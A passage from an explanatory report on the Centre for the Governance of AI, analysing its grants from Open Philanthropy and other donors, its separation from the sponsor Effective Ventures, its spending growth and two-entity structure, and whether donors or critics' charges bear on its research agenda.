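However, GovAI did not say how much of the $1.1 million in overheads was Effective Ventures' charge, and its report does not give the sponsor's rate. At an assumed 5% to 15% of GovAI's spending, the charge would have been between $195,000 and $585,000, or from a sixth to just over half of the overheads. The rest could include rent, insurance and software.

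It is also unclear where GovAI counted its operations staff. By May 2024 it listed 25 people, eight of them in non-research jobs. If the overheads included operations salaries, they covered recruitment and fellowship management as well as administration. The 28% is therefore a poor measure of the cost of having a sponsor.

The accounts show how quickly GovAI was growing. In its first eight months under Effective Ventures, it spent at a rate of roughly £1 million a year. The £4.9 million it had in June 2022 would have lasted more than four years at that rate, but about a year and a half at the 2023 rate.

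### A grant that grew

GovAI's largest known grant from this period came from Open Philanthropy in May 2023, for general support. Its publicly recorded amount has changed at least twice.

| Version of the grant page | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original | Unknown |
| After the revision of March 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| After the revision of July 2024 | $3,000,000 |

Open Philanthropy had already revised the amount to $1.5 million in March, and that revision could have been an increase, a cut or a correction. Good Ventures' copy of Open Philanthropy's entry gives no reason for the July increase.

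Open Philanthropy dates the $3 million grant to May 2023, but it probably added half of the money in 2024, after the first global AI Safety Summit and after GovAI had published some of its most widely read work on regulation. The award date can therefore make the whole sum look like a quick response to the strong interest that governments began to take in advanced AI in early 2023.

In the spring of 2024, GovAI wrote in its own report that it was about to secure a large new commitment from Open Philanthropy, which would cover most of its expenses for two years and leave room for growth. The increase, which was on record by July, may have been a first part of that commitment, but it was too small to be all of it. Two years of expenses at the 2023 level would have come to $7.8 million, so covering most of them would have taken more than $3.9 million.

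Open Philanthropy may have added money to an existing grant just because it was convenient. GovAI was still under its sponsor but preparing to leave, and Open Philanthropy could have topped up the old grant without waiting for a new organisation to exist. This is a guess, as neither side has explained the decision.

### Smaller grants

Open Philanthropy also made two small project grants in 2022. The larger was $50,532 for a workshop on compute governance, which means regulating AI through computing hardware. Open Philanthropy said GovAI would bring together specialists in large-model infrastructure, chip design and governance to discuss ideas that could reduce existential risk. The smaller grant was $19,200 for a research assistant. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, a page in a database of grant records, dates both to September 2022.

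The same database lists $116,000 from Jaan Tallinn in the first 2023 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Effective Ventures as the receiving charity. That was about 3% of GovAI's spending for the year and a fifth of the $591,000 Tallinn had given in late 2021. GovAI listed its large donors for 2023 as Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and did not include Tallinn. Small donors gave more than $100,000 in total, which may have been about as important to GovAI's budget as Tallinn's grant.

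A field-building grant of $441,613 is harder to date. Open Philanthropy titles it "February 2025", but according to the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, it followed "our December 2021 support". Open Philanthropy made several other grants to GovAI between those dates, so this one may date from 2022 or 2023.

The title is still probably right. The December 2021 grant was the last one for field-building, and the new grant's description uses almost the same words, so whoever wrote it may have meant the previous grant of the same kind. Open Philanthropy also lists the new grant among those from late 2024 and early 2025. The database appears to copy the funder's date, so it adds no independent support. Without further evidence, it is safest to leave the $441,613 out of GovAI's income under its sponsor.

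### Staff, fellows and departures

In its first months at Effective Ventures, GovAI hired a team and set up a policy group to study what governments and companies could do about advanced AI. It also prepared a new Research Scholars programme, which offered one-year posts. Scholars could build expertise and pursue their own research without GovAI having to promise them permanent jobs.

The three-month fellowship grew faster, doubling from 12 places in 2022 to 24 in 2023, when 670 people applied, about 28 for each place. The centre also took on 13 Research Scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024. One scholar from the first group went on to lead a team at the British think tank Demos, another led a project at the American research organisation RAND, and a third founded an organisation for talks between Chinese and American researchers.

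GovAI also tried out an eight-week course for people in or near American policy jobs. It was pleased with the results but did not immediately repeat the course.

By May 2024, GovAI's staff list had 25 people, including nine Research Scholars and eight core researchers. Some of the core researchers still had other employers. Robert Trager, for example, now directed a separate AI governance initiative at Oxford. GovAI therefore had far fewer permanent researchers than its staff list suggests.

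GovAI also lost three experienced people. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the organisation after it left Oxford, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowship, also went to Anthropic. Lennart Heim moved to RAND to lead work on technical governance but stayed on at GovAI as an adjunct fellow.

For an organisation that trains people for the field, such departures are partly a success. But le Roux and Bluemke had run programmes and operations, and GovAI needed that experience itself as it grew. From the summer of 2023 the chief of staff, Georg Arndt, covered operations as well as his own job, until GovAI hired Ryan Fugate to lead them. (Arndt had previously been chief executive of the Future of Humanity Foundation, the small charity that FHI's leaders had set up.)

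### Leaving the sponsor in 2024

GovAI had always called its sponsorship temporary, so the November 2023 decision set a deadline for a departure it already intended. Effective Ventures expected the whole process to take one to two years. Its announcement did not name GovAI, and one reader asked whether GovAI was leaving too. GovAI confirmed in its next annual report that it was.

To leave a sponsor, a project usually first needs a legal entity with a bank account and, for tax-deductible American gifts, recognition as a charity. Its employees then move to the new entity, which needs its own payroll and, for many foreign staff in Britain, permission to sponsor visas. Landlords and suppliers have to agree to new contracts. The sponsor pays the project's remaining bills and transfers the rest of the project's money, which is still subject to any donor restrictions.

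The new organisation has to be able to do this work before the sponsor stops, so for a while it pays both its own staff and the sponsor. Hiring five operations staff six months before the handover, at a hypothetical $80,000 a year each, would add $200,000 in costs without changing the project's research.

In the first half of 2024, GovAI hired three operations associates, Leia Wang, Arianna Bosio and William Ehlers, who joined Fugate to take over functions that Effective Ventures had managed. GovAI spent about $790,000 that year on contract services, a category that includes legal costs, but did not say how much of this was for the separation.

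GovAI also had to replace the trustees' authority. It created an American and a British entity, and its advisers, who until then could only make recommendations, became the basis of a formal board. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy stopped overseeing GovAI just as the role gained legal power.

GovAI gives no exact date for the separation, but was still preparing for it in spring 2024 and had finished by the end of the year. It reported no disruption to its programmes. Effective Ventures shrank as its projects left. According to OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, the British charity had 109 employees in the year to June 2024 and 68 the following year, and its income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million.

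## A separate organisation, 2024 to 2026

Seven years after the programme began at Oxford, GovAI registered a company in Britain, giving it its own employer there. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* dates the registration to 7 August 2024, so GovAI's British operations can't have fully separated from Effective Ventures before then.

The other part of the organisation is an American charity, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., which controls the British company. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) calls the two GovAI US and GovAI UK.

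### How the two entities fit together

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. GovAI US probably controls GovAI UK by being its only member, which would let it appoint and remove the directors. Effective Ventures had the reverse arrangement, with its British charity as the sole member of its American one until December 2022 (EV UK, 2023).

The structure suits an organisation whose largest donor is in America and whose main office is in Britain. Americans can usually deduct gifts to an American charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a foreign company. If a donor in California gives $1 million to GovAI US, for example, and GovAI wants to spend $600,000 of it on researchers in London, GovAI US transfers that amount to GovAI UK, which pays the salaries, payroll taxes and rent. If GovAI UK's directors tried to spend the money on something outside the charity's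 purposes, GovAI US could replace them. GovAI said the arrangement was meant to provide this kind of control, since both entities must serve only charitable, scientific and educational purposes.

The board of GovAI US has five members.

| Director | Position in GovAI's 2025 report | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ding | George Washington University | Wrote GovAI's 2018 report on China |
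| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | GovAI adviser from 2021 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | Former senior member of FHI's staff |
| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | FHI researcher, GovAI adviser from 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | GovAI adviser from 2021 |

Allan Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left when this board replaced the advisory one. Going by the positions in the table, no director now works for an AI company or for a donor that GovAI has named. The directors also normally have powers the advisers lacked, such as refusing a donation or dismissing the executive director.

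GovAI vetted dozens of candidates before its board invited Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh to join, but both already had ties to GovAI. Directors who know an organisation this well can judge its research, but they may be slower to question its assumptions.

GovAI UK's smaller board consists of Ord and two employees, Markus Anderljung and operations manager Paul Harding. Because staff hold two of its three seats, it is a weak check on GovAI's management. Independent oversight comes from the American board, which Ord also sits on.

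### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2024

Open Philanthropy remained GovAI's largest known donor after the separation.

| Award | Amount | Published term |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, probably October | $2,500,000 | None |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | None |
| May 2025 | $1,000,000 | None |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | None |

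The two November grants have the same title, but Open Philanthropy confirmed in its description of the larger one that they are separate. The February figure covers two grants, which Good Ventures recorded together without giving the amount of each.

In both November descriptions, Open Philanthropy referred to its earlier support in "October 2024", but no grant on its list has that date. This was most likely the $2.5 million grant, which has only the year in its title. Open Philanthropy described that grant as following its May 2023 support, and the next support it mentions anywhere is from October 2024. A separate October grant would have to be missing from the list, so anyone who adds one to the $2.5 million is probably counting the same money twice.

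The $1 million figure for May 2025 has the weakest evidence, since Good Ventures mentioned support that month but gave no amount. *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, in the Longterm Wiki database, provides some further evidence that there was a May grant. It counts twelve grants from Open Philanthropy, two more than the funder's own list of November 2025, and the May and June awards would account for the difference.

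One more grant, of $441,613 for field-building, probably dates from February 2025. It is not in the table because Open Philanthropy's description does not make the date clear.

The published records show no grant after June 2025, but this is weak evidence that funding stopped. GovAI would hardly have planned to enlarge its research team by 25% to 50% in 2026 and open a second office without expecting more money. That money could include an unpublished grant from its largest donor or large gifts from other donors.

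### Other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant was $756,000, more than the $591,000 that Jaan Tallinn gave through the fund in late 2021. But only $60,000 of the 2025 total was an ordinary grant. The other $696,000 was a matching pledge, which a donor pays only to the extent that other people give.

The value of such a pledge depends on how much the recipient can raise. Assuming a one-to-one match, GovAI would need to raise $696,000 from other donors to collect the whole pledge. If it raised only $200,000, it would receive $260,000 from the fund, although the grant database would still show $756,000. GovAI thanked the fund in its report for 2025 but did not say how much of the match it had raised.

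A donation match encourages a charity to look for new donors and those donors to give. It brings in less new money than it appears to if the donors would have given anyway.

GovAI named several other large supporters for 2024: Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the private donor Frank Batten IV and "several anonymous donors". For 2025 it named Longview again and thanked people who had given through two donation websites, Giving What We Can and Every.org. It published no amounts, so outsiders can't tell what share of the budget each donor provided.

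### What GovAI spent

GovAI's spending roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Applications for the fellowship | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Applications per place | 28 | 269 | 222 to 243 |

The higher figure for the 2025 fellows fits GovAI's statement that the number rose by 125%, since a 125% increase from 36 gives 81. With 74 fellows, the rise would be 106%. Either way, places grew slightly faster than applications in 2025, so an applicant's chances improved a little after falling sharply the year before.

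At this scale, even rejecting applicants costs money. Spending five minutes on each of 18,000 applications would take 1,500 hours, or most of a full-time job for a year. GovAI hired two recruitment specialists in 2025.

The fellowship also seems to lead to jobs. GovAI reported that about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. It did not report how many of the strongest rejected applicants found such jobs, so the figure doesn't show how much difference the fellowship made.

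GovAI published its costs as rounded percentages, from which the following amounts are calculated.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and fellows | $3.6 million | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Facilities and equipment | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Contract services, events, travel and other operations | $1.8 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |

Staff costs nearly doubled, although the average number of full-time staff rose only from about 25 to about 35. The increase in fellows from 36 to 81 explains part of the difference. Each fellow stays for three months, so their combined work rose from 9 person-years to about 20. If GovAI's staff figures exclude fellows, the cost per person-year, counting both, rose from roughly $107,000 to $129,000. More senior hires, London and Washington salaries, or a weaker dollar could have contributed to that rise.

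Some of the new spending was to prepare for later growth. GovAI enlarged its recruitment and personnel teams, and expected its operations staff to be able to support up to 30 more employees and over 100 fellows a year. Its research team grew from 11 people to 17. The 2025 budget is therefore a poor measure of what that year's research cost.

### London and Washington

Facilities were the fastest-growing cost because GovAI moved. In April 2025 it left Oxford, where it had stayed after leaving the university, for a larger office in King's Cross in central London. (GovAI UK already had a registered address in London, but that is only a legal address for official letters.)

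GovAI said it was changing cities to recruit from a larger pool, be nearer to policymakers, and have closer contact with other civil society organisations. It expected the move to disrupt its staff.

The new office let GovAI hold more events of its own. In November 2025 it marked two years since the first global AI Safety Summit with talks by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and by Jade Leung. Leung had been one of GovAI's first project managers and was now the prime minister's adviser on AI.

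The $2.4 million for facilities and equipment includes the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. GovAI didn't publish that cost separately, so it is unclear how much lower the total would be in an ordinary year.

GovAI moved into Washington more gradually. In 2024 it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers, even though most of its known funding came from America. It hired two Research Scholars in 2025 to work on American policy, and planned a course for congressional and executive staff. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned to open an office there in 2026 for later fellows and a growing group of long-term researchers.

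A second office adds costs that are hard to reverse, because a charity can cancel a workshop if a grant doesn't arrive but still owes rent on a lease. Most of Open Philanthropy's money in this period came without a published term, so outsiders cannot tell whether GovAI's funding lasts as long as its commitments.

### Why neither country's accounts give the whole picture

GovAI US has to file an annual tax return, Form 990, and GovAI UK has to file accounts at Companies House. These public filings should eventually give more detail than GovAI's annual reports. Each covers one legal entity, so a reader who finds only one will underestimate the organisation's size.

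Suppose donors give $10 million to GovAI US and $1 million directly to GovAI UK. GovAI US spends $4 million itself and transfers the other $6 million to London. GovAI UK then spends that $6 million and its own $1 million. (These amounts are invented.)

| | Spending |
|---|---|
| American tax return | $10 million |
| British accounts | $7 million |
| The two added together | $17 million |
| Actual spending by the whole organisation | $11 million |

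The American return leaves out the $1 million that went directly to Britain, and it lists the $6 million as a transfer without showing how the money was spent. The British accounts leave out GovAI US's own spending. Adding the two counts the transfer twice, so the correct method is to subtract it once from the sum.

The periods don't match either, since GovAI UK's first accounts cover almost 17 months, from August 2024 to 31 December 2025. They were due by 7 May 2026. Anyone who took them for a single year's accounts would overestimate annual British spending. Small British companies can also omit the statement of income and spending from their public filings, so the accounts may show little more than what the company owned and owed at the end of the period.

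The records have a further gap for 2024, because GovAI's annual report doesn't show how it combined the parts of its $6.07 million total. Until the separation, GovAI's costs belonged in the accounts of Effective Ventures, whose British and American charities no longer published combined figures, so the total could be spread over four legal entities. GovAI's 2024 accounts were its first to be audited, which should make its own total more reliable.

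These filings probably do not name the donors, because the public version of an American charity's return normally leaves them out. An estimate of funder concentration therefore has to start from the donors' own records.

### How much came from Open Philanthropy

The six awards in the table of Open Philanthropy's grants total $10,295,207, equal to 57% of the $17.97 million GovAI spent in 2024 and 2025 combined.

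The Centre's funding total for 2024 and 2025 depends on what is counted. Open Philanthropy added $1.5 million to its 2023 grant, apparently in mid-2024, based on the final amount in Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*. A search for awards from 2024 and 2025 misses this money.

| Open Philanthropy money included | Amount | Share of two years' spending |
|---|---|---|
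| Six awards | $10.3 million | 57% |
| Six awards, without the poorly documented one of May 2025 | $9.3 million | 52% |
| Six awards and the field-building grant | $10.7 million | 60% |
| Six awards and the addition to the 2023 grant | $11.8 million | 66% |
| Six awards, the field-building grant and the addition | $12.2 million | 68% |

The 57% estimate counts the two November 2024 grants in full, although they run for more than one year. If GovAI spends them evenly from the start of that month, it will have used about $467,000 by the end of 2025 and have $533,000 left for later years. Excluding the unused part lowers the estimate to 54%.

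The grants with no published term could affect the share much more. If the $2.8 million granted in June 2025 was meant to last two years from July, only $700,000 of it would count towards 2025, and the share would fall from 54% to 43%. But GovAI may also have spent part of its older Open Philanthropy grants in 2024. Any such money would have to be added to the calculation, and nobody outside the two organisations can make that correction.

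The estimate compares Open Philanthropy's grants with GovAI's spending, so unlisted gifts from Open Philanthropy would raise it, but unlisted gifts from other donors would not change it. Open Philanthropy's grants equalled 57% of spending, but if GovAI raised $12 million from other donors in these years and saved much of it, those grants would be less than half of its income.

With those reservations, a reasonable estimate is between half and two-thirds. This is consistent with GovAI's statement in its conflict of interest policy that most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy. But that statement covers GovAI's whole history, and the policy was out of date in other respects.

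A share of this size would be hard to replace. If 57% of GovAI's 2025 budget disappeared, the remaining $5.1 million would not cover what it spent in 2024, before it had the London office and ten of its current staff. Reserves could delay cuts, but GovAI doesn't publish their size in its annual reports.

### The forecast of 2024

In the spring of 2024 GovAI expected a single new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years, with room for growth. By the end of that year Open Philanthropy had added $1.5 million and awarded another $3.5 million. The $5 million total was 64% of what GovAI would have needed for two years at its 2023 level of spending.

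GovAI then grew far beyond that level, so the same $5 million equalled only 28% of what it actually spent in 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy awarded another $6.8 million in 2025, which brought its contribution back to about two-thirds of that spending.

GovAI was therefore right that one donor would cover most of its costs, but the published money came as a series of awards. (Open Philanthropy could have made one large promise in private and recorded it in parts. Even so, it published different terms for the two November grants, which suggests that it did not treat all the money as a single package.)

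### The search for more donors

In its report for 2023 and again a year later, GovAI pledged to diversify its funding. In the second report, it said it expected to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find a wider range of donors, and that this would make the organisation more resilient.

American tax law gives it another reason to do so. After its first five years, a charity funded mainly by donations usually has to show that at least a third of its support over a five-year period came from the public or from government. Gifts from any one individual or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. If a charity received $50 million over five years, including $30 million from one foundation, only $1 million of the foundation's money would count, and the charity would need almost $16 million in other qualifying support. Gifts from other public charities usually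 count in full. A charity that falls short of a third can try to pass a looser test, with a minimum of 10%.

GovAI's pledges have had modest results so far. In 2021 Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the money GovAI raised. In 2024 and 2025 it funded an estimated half to two-thirds of GovAI's spending. The two measures differ, but they don't suggest a large change.

Other donors gave about $1.3 million in 2021 and have probably given more since. In 2024 and 2025 GovAI spent between $5.7 million and $8.7 million more than the Open Philanthropy awards counted above, depending on which awards are included. Some of that may have come from savings, including old Open Philanthropy grants, but new donors probably paid for a good part of it. Open Philanthropy's share did not clearly fall, because its grants grew too.

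GovAI's report for 2025 lists more than ten new operations staff, none with the title of fundraiser. The list may be incomplete, and GovAI now asks possible donors to write to an address that begins with "development", the usual word for fundraising in American charities. The report also sets out plans for about 100 fellows, a larger research team and the Washington office, but does not renew GovAI's pledge to diversify its funding.

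## Whether donors shaped the research agenda

Open Philanthropy funded an estimated half to two-thirds of GovAI's spending in 2024 and 2025, so GovAI has reason to care what this donor thinks. A donor can influence research without giving instructions, and different kinds of influence leave different evidence.

Donors can shape a research agenda most directly by restricting a grant to a particular topic, such as chip exports. Grant applications and descriptions would normally record such a restriction, and the work would probably start after the money arrived and stop when it ran out.

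A donor can also fund people who already agree with it. Comparing the researchers' work before and after the grant would then reveal nothing, because nobody has to change their mind. Better evidence would be that they held their views before the grant, or that the donor turned down equally good applicants with other views. The effect on a field can still be large. Suppose ten groups have five researchers each, and three of the groups study extreme risks. If a donor pays each of those three to hire ten more people, the share of researchers who study extreme risks rises from 30% to 56% without anyone changing subject.

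Donor influence is hardest to detect when it works through hiring and researchers' caution. Managers may prefer candidates whose interests suit a donor, and researchers may avoid a conclusion that could endanger next year's budget. An abandoned draft, a rejected candidate or testimony from former staff would be evidence of this. No such evidence about GovAI appears to have become public. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who want a career in a small field with few donors have good reason to keep quiet.

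Open Philanthropy tied very little of its money to a research topic. Only one of the ten grants on its November 2025 list has a published purpose that names a specific subject. That grant was for the compute governance workshop and made up 0.4% of the total. Another 23% was for field-building, which left the choice of topics open, and most of the rest was general support. The first grants to Yale and Oxford were narrower, but they paid for projects that Dafoe had chosen himself.

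### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy's fullest statement of its aims in this period is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from December 2020. The donor wanted to improve the outcomes of "transformative AI", meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and especially to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It acknowledged that few people working on AI governance shared this focus.

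Grantees did not have to share it either. Open Philanthropy expected much of the work it funded to deal with more immediate problems, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. Its preference is hard to test because almost any subject GovAI has studied could meet that condition.

Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty" and showed how it affects the value of a $1 million grant.

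| | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that cannot backfire | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that can backfire | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of success, but the possibility of harm halves the expected benefit. This reasoning favours research over advocacy, since people who campaign for a law assume it is a good idea, while research can help show whether it is.

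Open Philanthropy supported advocacy for goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for establishing that advanced AI systems are reliable. It named GovAI as a grantee for two other purposes: learning which goals would improve the outcome of transformative AI, and building the field. It named two Washington think tanks, CSET and the Wilson Center, as grantees for training and advice to governments.

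(The same account lists 37 grants with some connection to AI governance and guesses how much of each went to the subject. For the 2018 award to FHI, the guess is less than 35%, which fits the small share estimated earlier for GovAI's team.)

### The agenda of 2018

GovAI's first published agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), addressed extreme outcomes, which also interested the donor. It divided the field into three parts. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do and how fast it may improve. "AI politics" covers the conflicting aims of companies, governments and the public. "Ideal governance" covers the arrangements that everyone might agree to build.

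Dafoe said he concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who gave them priority, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He thanked about 40 people for their help, including Jaan Tallinn, who later donated to GovAI, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

This shows that donors contributed ideas as well as money, but not that they controlled the research agenda. Dafoe quoted Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which was close to the one Open Philanthropy used in 2020, and then chose a broader definition. He counted AI as transformative if it could radically change welfare, wealth or power, even if the change was smaller than the Industrial Revolution. He thought this would help researchers learn from other work on AI but might distract them from the most important effects. He also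 declined to tell the field what to work on first.

The dates suggest that Open Philanthropy chose someone who already agreed with it. Dafoe turned to AI and started the Yale group in 2016. He finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017, the month of Open Philanthropy's award to Yale, so the award could hardly have led to the draft. He could still have written it with the donor in mind, because Karnofsky had published Open Philanthropy's case for work on AI risk the year before.

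### How the agenda changed

GovAI's subjects shifted considerably between 2018 and 2025.

| Subject | 2018 agenda | 2023 to early 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A page at most | Safety standards and possible licences for the most advanced models | Supervision of developers, thresholds based on computing power |
| Company safety practices | Which institutions promote safety | Expert survey, internal audits | Outside reviews of whether companies keep their commitments |
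| Computing hardware | One input to AI progress | Identity checks on cloud customers | Cost of data centres |
| Jobs and inequality | A short section | First staff researcher on automation | Effects on companies and legal work |
| International relations | A central subject, with about seven pages on security | International institutions, export controls | Export promotion, sharing AI's benefits |
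| AI agents | No section | Ways to make their activity visible | Shared protocols, analysis of incidents |

The move towards regulation is the largest change in the research agenda, and demand from governments explains much of it. In 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, the United States issued an executive order on AI, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The Centre for the Governance of AI described the surge of interest as "the moment we had spent years preparing for". It wrote memos for British officials and advised the American government on chip export controls.

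But GovAI had already noticed the change in 2021, and attributed it to a maturing field, policymakers' growing interest in regulation and the wishes of some of its own people. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July 2023, about four months before the summit.

Donor preference is a weaker explanation. In December 2020 Open Philanthropy said publicly that it was unsure whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk. GovAI's researchers later helped write a paper that made one of the earliest detailed cases for such regulation. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind by 2023, but it had not called for such a paper in its published views.

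Compute governance is the subject on which direct donor influence is most plausible, since Open Philanthropy made a grant for a workshop on it in September 2022, before most of GovAI's papers on the subject. However, the grant equalled only 1.3% of GovAI's spending in 2023, and Lennart Heim was already working on compute governance at GovAI. The grant may still have had a large effect for its size, because a workshop can start a line of research with little money. It is unclear whether GovAI or Open Philanthropy first proposed the workshop.

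Events are a better explanation for the work on open-sourcing, which means releasing a model so that anyone can download and modify it. GovAI's researchers concluded in a report that the risks of releasing some highly capable models in the near future might outweigh the benefits. Officials in America, Britain and the European Union were debating the same question, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based a report of its own on GovAI's.

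Governments' changing priorities also help explain GovAI's American work in 2025. GovAI studied exports, data centres and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, a task the American government's AI Action Plan had assigned to the department. New laws in California, New York and the European Union also gave AI companies reasons to seek advice on managing risk.

Staff interests are easier to see in the other workstreams. Luca Righetti joined in early 2025 and started the team's work on threat modelling, which means working out step by step how someone could use AI to cause harm. Alan Chan worked on making AI agents' activity visible before he helped develop the idea of shared infrastructure for them.

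In economics, GovAI hired Sam Manning in 2023 because it expected the automation of work to become more important to policymakers. By 2025 he was studying how many of a company's tasks language models could affect. He had also taken part in a controlled trial of legal work in which AI raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks.

International security was no longer central to GovAI's research, although Open Philanthropy considered great-power competition especially relevant to transformative AI. CSET was already covering that subject with Open Philanthropy funding, so GovAI may have had less reason to cover it. GovAI planned to return to part of it in 2026 by studying governments' use of AI, including military use.

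Overall, the changes follow policy debates and individual researchers more closely than grants. This evidence shows much more about which questions GovAI asked than about whether a donor's views affected the answers.

### The charge that donors distorted policy

In October 2023 *Politico* investigated an American fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings in *Fortune*, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Fellows worked for each of the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network's interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would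 restrain technology companies sooner.

The fellowship belonged to the Horizon Institute, which received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the two organisations were separate. According to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, he said that Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until it could set up its own legal entity. He denied that the donor had a say in selecting, training or placing fellows. Even if that is right, Open Philanthropy's funding helped create the programme.

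GovAI did not run that fellowship, but it similarly lends researchers to the British government. In its annual reports, GovAI describes these secondments as a way to help officials and give researchers experience, but does not say who pays the salaries. If GovAI pays them, its donors are funding part of the government's work on AI.

Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted that *Politico* had tracked the influence of effective altruism in Britain too. The campaign group The Citizens (2023) examined members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government body behind the AI Safety Summit. One member, the researcher David Krueger, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million, almost all of it from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which have also supported GovAI. The Citizens concluded that effective altruism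 and large technology companies had together put distant catastrophes on the summit's agenda at the expense of present harms. The group printed no replies from the people it named.

These grants show that members of a small network had the same donors, but not that the money changed anyone's views. The donors may have chosen Krueger for the work he was already doing. The summit also covered more subjects than The Citizens had expected. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which took part, governments discussed misinformation and cyberattacks as well as the possibility of losing control of AI.

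Other critics object to the ideas themselves. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an opinion piece in the British online magazine spiked, complained that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It borrowed the acronym "TESCREAL" from the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru, who use it for a group of beliefs about technology and the future that includes effective altruism and longtermism. The piece argued that these movements would have remained obscure without large amounts of money. This is a polemical version of the argument about selection, and it is plausible on that point, since GovAI could hardly have grown as it did without donors who shared its concerns.

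Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more moderate case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the German group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme claims about superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, weaken AI governance. GovAI's research on jobs and company audits is closer to what they want than its 2018 agenda was, although that agenda already included inequality and unemployment.

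### Licences and large companies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher quoted in *Politico*'s investigation, argued that Open Philanthropy favoured licences for AI developers because only a few large companies, including companies in the donor's network, could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

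Raji's argument applies to GovAI because *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licensing as one option. Its authors included Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. A small developer could reasonably ask why its largest competitors' employees were helping to design the rules.

The paper also discussed the disadvantages of regulation, and proposed it only for the most advanced models. In the same year GovAI published *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, in which Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek warned that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly and called on competition authorities to act. A research group that wanted to protect large companies would have had little reason to publish it. But this does not answer Raji's point about licences, because a rule can help the largest companies even if nobody intended it to.

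### Political attacks

In a letter dated 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the American attorney general to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Cruz pointed to GovAI's meetings with American policymakers, its comments to federal agencies and a conference it was hosting with Britain's AI Safety Institute. He thought GovAI had also helped shape draft American guidance on the misuse of advanced models, which cited its work several times.

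A GovAI spokesperson told the Reuters journalist Martin Coulter that GovAI was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required.

GovAI's director and most of its activity were in Britain, as the letter said. Cruz described the American branch as a "shell subsidiary" of a British organisation, but GovAI's annual report for 2024 says that the American nonprofit controls the British company. Most of GovAI's known funding is also American. The published passages identify no foreign government that pays GovAI or directs its work.

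Cruz also accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy", because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics in *Politico* had accused GovAI's largest donor of diverting attention from immediate problems. Each complaint fits only part of GovAI's research.

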